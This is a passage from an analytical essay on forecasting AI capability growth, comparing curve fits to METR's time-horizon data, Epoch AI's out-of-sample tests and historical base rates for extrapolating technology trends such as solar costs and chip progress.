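| Two-part model, splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 min |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 min |

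The single S-curve has by far the lowest error, but Ge and colleagues list several reasons not to make much of that. They measured every error on the data they had used for fitting. Their models also have more adjustable numbers than METR's exponential, which has two, while the single S-curve has three. Only the single S-curve was fitted to minimize the error shown in the table. METR's line minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part models are fitted to success and failure on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues also concede that nobody has tested the assumption that base and reasoning ability multiply, and that a fuller model would include other causes of progress. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and want to show that forecasts of it are fragile. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML has the same aim but a firmer title, *Position: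 AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

The next results counted against the curve. METR published one of them, a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, in December 2025, before the paper came out. That result alone was weak evidence, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and so included the 200-minute ceiling. GPT-5.2 then reached about six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, sixteen or more. These later values come from the enlarged suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to only a little over five hours, and Mythos Preview's horizon is three times that.

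*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, awards this curve first place among forecasts that flattened too early, ahead of official projections for solar power and birth rates. The essay accepts that every exponential ends eventually. Its complaint is that this fact contains no date, so anyone who expects growth to stop soon should say what will stop it. That is right, though a little hard on Ge and colleagues, who did name a mechanism and said they weren't making a rigorous forecast. (Then again, a paper that gives an inflection point to the day can't be surprised if readers check it.)

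Their broader point held up well. A curve with three adjustable numbers matched seven years of data to within a few minutes, but its predictions were wrong by a factor of three or more within months. A close fit to past horizons is evidently a very poor guide to the next ones, and that applies to exponentials too.

The two-part model is harder to judge. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026. From 173 minutes in November 2025, that trend would reach only about five hours by May 2026, and Mythos Preview exceeded both the trend and the projection. But the model's main prediction, that growth will end without another breakthrough, concerns the period after June 2026, and METR's suite stopped giving usable values before then. METR's November 2026 plot, which uses longer tasks, is a better test of that prediction, and Newsroom America's report that some capabilities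 are still growing exponentially counts against an abrupt stop.

### Why minutes and log minutes favor different curves

Ge and colleagues and METR looked at much the same horizons and got very different inflection points, mainly because they measured the misses differently.

Suppose a curve predicts exactly half the true horizon for two models. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon was 8.5 minutes on the original tasks, the error is 4.25 minutes, or about 18 when squared. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, the error is 86.5 minutes, or about 7,500 when squared. A fit that minimizes squared error in raw minutes gives the second error more than 400 times the weight of the first. In log minutes the two errors are equal, because each prediction is off by one doubling.

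When a curve is fitted to raw minutes, the last few models determine nearly all of the fit, and missing GPT-2 by a factor of a hundred adds almost nothing to the total error. From February to November 2025, the records in this dataset were 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. That is close to a steady climb of about 13 minutes a month. An S-curve fits these points well because it is nearly straight around its inflection point, while an exponential fits them less well because it has to keep getting steeper. In log minutes, the climb from seconds to minutes between 2019 and 2023 counts as much as the climb from one hour to three, and a straight line fits both.

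Whether to fit the curve in minutes or log minutes depends on the measurement errors. Both fits used ordinary least squares, which assumes that every point is equally precise. The 95% interval was 4 to 16 minutes for that version of GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The second interval is almost 30 times as wide in minutes, but the ratio of top to bottom is fairly similar, at about four for the first and five for the second. Log minutes therefore suit this data much better. The S-curve's typical miss of five minutes should also have been a warning, because a curve that passes within minutes of points with hours of uncertainty must be fitting some of the noise.

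Plotting minutes on a log scale makes late slowdowns look small. If the best model had reached nine hours instead of the twelve expected from the trend, the chart would show a dip of less than half a doubling.

### Predicting data that a curve has not seen

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to the early part of the data and check how well they predict the rest. Epoch AI did this for each series in April 2026, repeatedly adding one more observation to the early part and refitting the curves. It decided beforehand to judge them mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data.

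It did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of its own built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The eight candidate curves were

- a straight line;
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others;
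- a line that could change slope at a breakpoint chosen from the data;
- five curves that bend upwards, from a slight logarithmic speedup to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

On three of the four measures, a single straight line since 2023 fit clearly worse than curves with a speedup. The two separate lines fit best overall. In this fit, reasoning models bring a one-off jump in performance and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. For METR's horizon, this means the doubling time shortened once and then held steady, which is a structural break (a lasting change in a trend's rate) rather than superexponential growth.

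WeirdML V2 was the exception: a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because AI companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but also notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a break in the trend. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in these fields, which makes it easy to use reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Progress may have sped up less on work without such checks.

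This test is better evidence than any comparison of how well curves fit old data, and I trust its main result, that progress on these measures got faster in 2024. But the winning curve benefits somewhat from hindsight, because nobody in early 2024 could have known to draw a separate line for a kind of model that didn't exist yet. Several other curves with a speedup also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate. The test also can't separate the effects of heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and greater use of computing power when models answer questions, because all three arrived within a few months of each other.

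Most importantly for judging whether progress will plateau, none of the eight candidate curves was an S-curve, and five could only bend upwards. The test checks whether growth sped up, so even if the two lines fit best, that doesn't show that the steeper one will continue.

Ge and colleagues and Epoch AI both think that reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and lifted progress above where it would otherwise have been, but they disagree about what kind of change this was. If reasoning is a technology with its own S-curve, the steep line will flatten once developers have made the easy improvements. If it opened up a way of training models that keeps producing gains as companies spend more on it, the line may stay steep for years. Knowing more about training methods and their costs would help settle this far more than fitting more curves.

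### Four shapes that fit equally well

In a forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) included a curve with a ceiling. Moss built one statistical model of all the successes and failures, whereas METR draws a line through horizons it has already estimated. In Moss's model, each task has a difficulty that rises with the logarithm of human time, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length can differ a lot. Each AI has an ability, which follows a chosen curve over time. The model estimates all of this together and, because it is Bayesian, gives a range of plausible values for every quantity.

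Moss tried four curves for ability. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from a discussion of when AI might fully automate coding.

| Ability over time | Horizon over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
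| Power law | superexponential, as fitted | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | levels off | almost never | almost never |

All four curves fit the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differ by at most about six points, which Moss considers too little to choose between them. Yet only three of the curves reach 125 years, with central dates more than two and a half years apart, and the fourth levels off before reaching a month.

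The straight-line version gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, but that interval holds only if the straight line is the right shape. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats METR's human task times as exact. In a fifth curve, ability becomes infinite on a finite date, but fitting that curve to the data left the estimated date where the starting assumptions had put it.

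The data gave some evidence about the curve's shape. The power law allowed for growth either slower or faster than exponential, and the estimate favored faster. A METR researcher replied that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending curve would probably best fit the older models, back to GPT-2. Moss then added those models and found that the comparison hardly changed, although the data now showed a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

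That kink also explains how Moss and Epoch AI can both be right. It is near the start of Moss's main dataset, so the analysis mostly covers the period after it. Growth got faster around 2024, and the horizons measured since then don't show whether the new pace is steady, still increasing or about to fall.

Much longer series can leave the same doubt. Nagy and colleagues examined six measures of information technology, such as storage density and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject simple exponential growth for all six because doubling times had been getting shorter. Three faster shapes remained possible: an exponential with one break, a double exponential (in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially) and a hyperbola. These curves lie close together over the historical period but diverge widely after it. The version with a break scored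 best on five of the six measures, but the margins were too small to show which shape was right. Nagy and colleagues also expected that version to forecast badly, since a trend that has changed once may well change again.

### Record-setting models and related releases

Most of these analyses keep only models that beat every earlier one, so an analyst can follow the best system at any time and ignore the many small or cheap ones. But a series of records can never fall. When progress stalls, the chart gains no new points, which is easy to overlook. A gap may not mean that progress stalled, since METR has skipped some notable releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and warns against treating its list as complete.

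Noise can also create records. Suppose ten models with exactly the same ability take a test in turn, so that only luck separates their scores. The second has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of beating both, and so on. Counting the first score, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. A plot of only the records would show a rising line even though nothing had improved. Luck can't account for the trend in METR's horizons, which have grown by a factor of seven or more a year, but it can hide the first months of a plateau.

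Epoch AI checked for this by preparing its data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another included all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, either the best result so far or a point on a line between successive records. Daily values help because companies now release models more often, and a burst of releases can look like faster progress when each release counts as one point. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

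Counting related models as independent evidence is also a mistake. The 15 models in Ge and colleagues' dataset include two versions of GPT-4, two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both o1-preview and o1. If the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet happened to suit METR's tasks unusually well, the second version, released four months later, probably did too, so its result adds little new evidence.

Nagy and colleagues build this into their statistics. In their model, the correlation between two deviations from the trend is

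e^(−|t − t′|/ρ)

where t and t′ are the two dates and ρ sets how quickly the resemblance fades. If ρ were one year, two releases four months apart would have a correlation of 0.72. Together they would tell us as much about the level of the trend as 2/(1 + 0.72), or about 1.2, independent releases. Nobody has established the right ρ for AI models, but an analysis that assumes no correlation will be too confident in its doubling time and too quick to prefer one shape over another.

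Repeated attempts by a single model have the same problem. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if a model's attempts at a task were independent, they would all agree about 60% of the time. They actually all agreed 83% of the time. A model that fails a task once will usually fail it again for the same reason, so eight attempts provide much less information than eight separate tests. New tasks, especially long ones, would reveal much more about the shape of the curve than further runs on the existing tasks, which would add little.

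## How often extrapolated technology trends have held

Many technologies improve exponentially for long periods. *Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) cites earlier work that described exponential laws for 62 of them, so a few years of exponential growth in what AI agents can do isn't unusual in itself. What matters for a forecast is how such trends behaved after someone extended them. That record looks good or bad depending on what counts as a failure:

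- The rate can leave its error band, the range that a forecaster gives around the central estimate. If someone predicts eightfold growth, give or take a factor of two, and the quantity only triples, the forecast has failed even though growth continued.
- The trend can stop, as the airspeed record did decades ago.
- A predicted product or event can fail to arrive by its date. The price of computing could fall exactly on schedule while the household robot that someone expected from it never went on sale.

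Researchers have measured how often outcomes fall outside forecasts' error bands and how often predicted events happen on time, but there is no comparable count of how often trends stop.

### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

The best evidence on error bands comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* They made hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at some past date and can be checked against what happened next. They started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to beer and PVC, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each one, they used six consecutive years of costs to forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, then moved the six-year window forward a year and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts in total.

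Their method treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t + 1) = y(t) + μ + shock

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average change in y per year), and the shock is a random number with a standard deviation of K. If the shocks were all zero, the cost would fall exactly exponentially. Farmer and Lafond made each forecast by starting from the latest cost and continuing at the average rate of the preceding five yearly changes.

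METR fits a straight line to the logarithms. If this year's cost is 10% above such a line, the forecast is that the excess will disappear. In a random walk the excess is permanent, so the forecast for every later year is also 10% higher. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

The table shows six of their technologies. A K of 0.24 means that a typical year's change misses the average by about a quarter.

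| Technology | Years of data | Cost halves about every | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 1.2 years | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | 1.4 years | 0.24 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 1.5 years | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 7 years | 0.15 |
| PVC | 23 | 10 years | 0.06 |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier. The relationship is strong (R² of 0.87), though Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect it.

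The forecast errors grew with time almost exactly as the random walk predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in its simplest version. The shocks were related, so a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every distance from 1 to 20 years, though the match is less impressive because they chose the strength of the relationship to fit those errors. With squared errors twice as large, the actual outcome would have fallen outside a 95% band based on the simple version about one time in six, instead of one in twenty. One in six is a reasonable base rate for a trend leaving its band.

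Forecasts also improved with longer histories, up to the 16 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond could properly test. This suggests that most rates of progress were fairly stable, because older data would make forecasts worse if rates often changed permanently. Several series do contain structural breaks, which Farmer and Lafond did not model. The measured errors include the effect of these breaks, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that the breaks aren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. In forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few series are long enough to test this.

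### The price of a short history

For the simplest version of the random walk, the expected squared error of a forecast is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from future shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the true drift. The second comes from estimating the drift. An error in the yearly rate gets multiplied by the number of years, so its square grows with τ², and a longer history makes it smaller.

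For a forecast five years ahead, the typical error is √(5 + 25/2) K, or 4.2 K, with two years of data and √(5 + 25/10) K, or 2.7 K, with ten. At the average rate, the price of a transistor falls by a factor of 12 in five years. There is about a two-in-three chance that the real factor will be between 6 and 24 if the forecast uses ten years of data, or between 4.5 and 33 if it uses two.

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the data, m. At longer horizons, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the rate.

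Measuring more often doesn't fix this. The estimated drift is the average of the yearly changes, and when one adds those up, every value in between cancels:

estimated drift = (last value − first value) / m

Monthly figures for the same two years would not reduce the forecast's expected squared error. There would be 24 changes instead of two, and the forecast would cover 60 steps instead of five. Each monthly shock has a twelfth of the yearly variance, so the expected squared error is K²/12 · (60 + 60²/24), which is again 17.5 K². Even perfect monthly data can't show whether the two years were typical. Frequent measurements do give a better estimate of K, and if single measurements are noisy, as METR's are, having several models near the start and end of the period helps to estimate those two values.

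These calculations assume that K is known. If the forecaster estimates it from the same short history, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With ten years of data (m = 10), this raises the expected squared error from 7.5 to 9.6. With three years or fewer, it isn't finite, so two years of data alone can't give a usable error band.

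METR's horizons doubled about every 3.7 months from November 2023 to December 2024, and at the same pace from then until November 2025. Two numbers can agree by luck, so a forecaster could instead take K from other technologies. For the five fastest in Farmer and Lafond's data (the top four in the table, and laser diodes), K is between about half and all of the yearly rate of improvement. If K were half the yearly rate for a horizon that doubles every four months, a one-year forecast based on two years of data would predict eightfold growth, with about a two-in-three chance that the real figure falls between 2.2-fold and 29-fold. This is only an illustration, since the values of K describe costs rather than test results and none of those technologies improved nearly as fast. AI progress may well be steadier than that, but two years are too short to establish it.

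### Trends that never enter the sample

The selection of technologies in these hindcasts favors trends that lasted. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data were available, then dropped 13 of the 66 for lack of significant improvement, including corn, crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Dropping them is sensible in a study of improving technologies, but they tested each full series, and a forecaster partway through wouldn't have known which technologies would pass.

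Long series also count for more, because the number of possible hindcasts rises steeply with a series' length. A series needs at least seven annual figures to produce one. Milk, with 79 years of data, provides about a fifth of the 6,391 hindcasts, while sorbitol, a sweetener with eight years, provides three. Giving every technology equal weight didn't change the results much, but equal weighting can't correct for technologies missing from the data. If a company abandons a technology after three promising years, it leaves a series too short to test, or none at all.

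The shortest of the 53 series covers eight years. METR's trend since 2019 is about that long, but the faster trend since 2024 is much shorter than any of the series. Farmer and Lafond's results are therefore useful for judging established trends but provide little evidence about whether a new one will last long enough to become established.

### Production, components and jumps

Forecasts might improve if they tracked cumulative production instead of time. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Solar modules are a good example in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). Their cumulative production grew by about 37% a year, and each doubling cut the cost by about 23%. Together these rates imply that cost fell by about 11% a year, which matches the trend over time.

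Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts for 51 technologies and gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. It still did only slightly better than a trend based on time alone, because production had grown at such a steady exponential rate that the two methods made nearly the same forecasts. The forecasts differ when production growth slows. If the logarithm of solar's cumulative production had risen half as fast, Wright's law would have predicted a cost decline of about 6% a year, while the time trend would still have predicted 11%. Much of the good record of time trends therefore comes from periods of steady production growth, and it may not carry over to other periods.

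A trend can also slow down without any change in what drives it. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) separates the cost of solar and wind power into components. Since 1990, the cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar farm have each fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install.

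Suppose a wind turbine and everything else each cost $600 per kilowatt, and the turbine's cost falls by 4% a year while the rest stays fixed. The total falls by 2% in the first year. After 25 years the turbine costs about $216 and is still falling by 4% a year, but the total falls by only about 1% because the turbine is a smaller share of it. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect solar to reach about $8 by 2050, or $12 to $15 if its costs follow Wright's law and deployment slows. A forecast that extended only wind's past average rate of decline would miss the floor, although it is visible in the component costs.

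Cost data may also make progress look smoother than it is. M'Hamdi and Jeong's *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For 29 measures of performance, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that the best 1% of products reached. They counted any increase of more than about 26% between readings as a substantial advance.

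Of 63 runs of such advances, 49 lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied on average 79% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. If performance quadrupled in the first year, that average would imply a gain of about 5.7 times after three years, whereas extending the first year's rate would predict 64 times. Part of this gap arises because the windows were chosen to start with an unusually good year, but it is still a reason not to extrapolate from one big jump. METR's horizons, by contrast, grew about elevenfold and then eightfold in successive intervals of roughly a year.

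M'Hamdi and Jeong then extended the analysis to 204 measures. Only 11% of the yearly observations contained a substantial advance, so a quiet year is normal for these components and is little evidence that progress has ended. They also tried to predict which measures would advance next. Adding 20 facts about the market, such as the number of competing manufacturers, to four facts about the measure's own history made the predictions worse in 15 of 19 test years, so extra information evidently doesn't guarantee a better forecast than simple extrapolation. When the larger model predicted a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time.

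A technology can advance fast enough to leave the error band around its earlier trend. In a 2020 update on its study of discontinuous progress, the research group AI Impacts reported searching 37 technology trends for sudden jumps. It found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The group deliberately looked at cases where people suspected a jump, so the count doesn't show how likely one is in an ordinary trend.

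### Did the predicted events arrive?

A forecast that a product will exist by 2030 comes true only if the trend holds, the forecaster has linked the trend to the product correctly, and someone builds the product. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked how often forecasts of this broader kind came true. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned the study, which covers 16 documents from the 1960s to 2000 on subjects from farming to spaceflight. Researchers extracted 761 usable forecasts of ten years or more and could determine whether 435 of them had come true.

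A forecast counted as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast made in 1990, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 35% of all forecasts and 37% of technology forecasts (47 of 128) succeeded. The table covers the main methods and excludes 12 extreme misses that Mullins removed from the full sample.

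| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 of 78 | 49% |
| Extending trends by judgment | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| Models | 41 of 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 10 of 58 | 17% |

Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. Numerical trends clearly did better, but the study's claim that every method beat guessing is too strong. Its test could only show that no method was significantly worse than guessing, and the experts' success rate was below 21%.

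The evidence that trends outperform expert forecasts is also weaker than the table suggests. The numerical trends come from three documents, one of them a United Nations projection of urban and rural populations, which change slowly. Most of the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 report, and some of those were for things that already existed. One was that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942.

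Most of the failed forecasts were for events with no recorded date, rather than events that happened at the wrong time. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 152 were for events that happened within the allowed period, 84 were for events that happened outside it, and 187 were for events with no recorded date. This affects another of Mullins's findings, that forecasts are equally likely to be too early and too late. An error in years can be calculated only for events that happened, so the comparison leaves out the other forecasts, many of which were presumably too early.

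Mullins also co-authored an earlier study that looked only at technology. In that study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues analyzed about 300 forecasts and tested nine possible influences on accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones. Mullins's later study found no effect of forecast length, but it included no forecasts of less than ten years.

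In Fye and colleagues' sample, experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The later study doesn't support the finding about experts, since only 19 of its 58 expert forecasts had come true, on time or not, compared with 52 of 78 numerical trends.

Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. For computers, a likely reason is that forecasters could extend Moore's law, an unusually long and steady trend. The result for robots is harder to interpret, especially given the many missed dates for driverless cars.

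Computing forecasts also did better than most in Richard Albright's 2002 assessment of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed as very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. His panel judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Mullins, who covered a wider range of subjects, gave the same book 12 successes out of 32. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reviewed forecasts of military technology made in the 1990s for the year 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. These success rates are hard to compare because the reviewers used different rules for what counts as correct, but none of them suggests that a product's arrival date is as predictable as an established cost trend.

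### Solar power and the forecasts that flattened too early

Official forecasts of solar power made the opposite error for years. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a well-known chart of projections from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. The agency repeatedly projected that yearly additions of solar capacity would level off, but they kept climbing. The United Nations made a similar error with birth rates, repeatedly projecting that their decline was about to slow.

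According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the models that climate researchers use to plan energy systems have also substantially overestimated the cost of renewables in the past, while forecasts based on historical trends did quite well. Baumgärtner and Farmer examined about 570 more recent projections from 13 such models. Several showed less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has, and about 85% put the cost of solar above the pair's own median forecast.

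Many projections started from costs that were already out of date. Once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting values, most of the projections agreed with their median. A forecast can therefore underestimate progress without assuming that progress will slow, because its starting value is out of date. This mistake is easy to make when the quantity changes quickly.

Extrapolating solar's growth has not worked perfectly either. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario that assumed a strong push for renewables but had solar panels supplying only 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar provided only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a smaller share of its total energy, so the extrapolation was much too high. The agency's scenario looks too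 low if anything like recent growth continues.

Farmer and Lafond warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, because the size of the market eventually limits production, while a cost can keep halving for a long time. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by around 2036 at their recent growth rates, so their deployment has to slow before then. The official forecasters mistakenly expected the slowdown almost immediately, year after year.

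### Lindy's law

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends using Lindy's law to estimate how long a trend will last when nothing is known about its causes. Under this rule, a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing the time since its last eruption. If the sign shows 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long cycle. If it shows ten minutes, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely.

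The numbers follow from one assumption, that we look at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the trend is t years old. It will end within the next s years only if its total life is less than t + s, which means that more than t/(t + s) of it has already passed. The chance of that is

P(ends within s years) = s/(t + s)

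For a seven-year-old trend, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. For a two-year-old trend, it is 2/4, or 50%. A trend always has a one-half chance of ending within a further period equal to its current age, so its median remaining life equals that age. "On average" is a little imprecise because the mean remaining life is infinite under this formula. A few trends would last so long that they outweigh all the others in the mean.

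The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander considers 2017, the year he gives for the first GPT model, but settles on 2019, the usual starting date for the scaling era. In that era, companies improved AI largely by training ever larger models. The table also includes 2024, when the time horizons METR measures began to grow faster.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within one year | Within two years | Within five years |
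|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 13% | 22% | 42% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 33% | 50% | 71% |

The right row depends on the claim. 2019 is a reasonable start for the trend "AI systems keep getting much better", but the trend "the horizon doubles every four months" began around 2024. Alexander applies the law to the time since a trend last changed shape, and a structural break is such a change, so his wording supports the later date. His 22% is therefore too low for anyone forecasting from the recent rate.

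But the next change in the trend could be a speedup, as the last one was. So if there is a 50% chance that the four-month doubling time ends within two years, the chance that progress levels off by then is smaller, though unknown. The law also doesn't predict what rate would replace the current one. Growth might return to a doubling every seven months, which is still more than threefold a year.

The assumption that people observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because they notice trends that have already produced striking results, and journalists write about a chart after it has climbed for a while. If people noticed trends only in the second half of a trend's life, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years would be 44% instead of 22%. If they noticed trends only in the first half, the chance would be zero, because at least seven more years would remain.

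Either bias is plausible for AI. Impressive results draw attention, so we are more likely to be looking at a trend late in its course. But METR and others began measuring agents when the agents could barely do anything, and researchers who watch a new field from the start will see many trends early. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 22% and 50% are rough starting points.

Alexander offers the law only for cases of real ignorance, and says the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand what produces it. Someone forecasting an epidemic wouldn't rely on its age alone if they knew how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For AI, some of the causes are well known, such as the cost of building data centers, but it is less clear why larger models keep performing better.

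## What sustains exponential growth and what ends it

A quantity grows exponentially when something behind it keeps multiplying. In technology this usually happens in one of three ways:

- Inputs grow exponentially. If a company doubles its research spending every year and results keep pace with spending, the results double too.
- The product speeds up its own development. Savings grow through the same kind of feedback, because the interest earns interest.
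- New technologies keep taking over from old ones. Each follows an S-curve, but the next starts rising before the last has flattened, and it has a higher ceiling.

AI agents draw on all three mechanisms, and each fails for different reasons, so it is hard to say how long their growth can last.

### Aircraft engines and computer chips

Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example of a succession of technologies. The record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and then ramjets. If each new type of engine has twice the top speed of the last and arrives 15 years later, the record doubles every 15 years on average, even though progress with each engine slows and stops. On a logarithmic chart, the record rises in steps along a straight line. This trend continues only if new engines keep arriving every 15 years and doubling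 the top speed, which nothing guarantees.

The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the record of about 3,500 km/h in 1976, and it still stands. As Alexander understands it, ramjets had reached their limit and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. (Strictly, the SR-71 had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed.) Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had flown about twice as fast in 1967. But too few customers wanted to pay for faster aircraft, so the trend ended partly for economic reasons.

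Whether progress in computer chips looks exponential can depend on the measure. According to Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Chipmakers then put several processors on each chip, so transistors per chip and computations per dollar kept growing exponentially. Growth in memory chip capacity slowed more gradually. Capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The price of hard drive storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011.

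### How long compute and spending can keep growing

The main input to AI is compute, the amount of calculation used to train and run models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Multiplied together, these account for the fivefold growth.

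Longer training runs will probably stop contributing to growth soon. Runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Runs longer than that make little economic sense, since a company that waits can start with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless companies made up the difference with more chips per run.

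They can do that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of that year. If they started at 20% and kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% after five years. The stock may grow more slowly, since the capacity of newly sold chips is rising only 2.5-fold a year. If the stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the world's.

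Money may run short sooner. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI expects the world's AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. If that spending grew by 70% a year, roughly the recent pace at the largest cloud companies, and GDP stayed the same, it would equal 5% of US GDP in 2027, 9% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 25% in 2030. Spending could conceivably grow at that rate for two more years, but four more years would require AI to transform the economy that pays for it.

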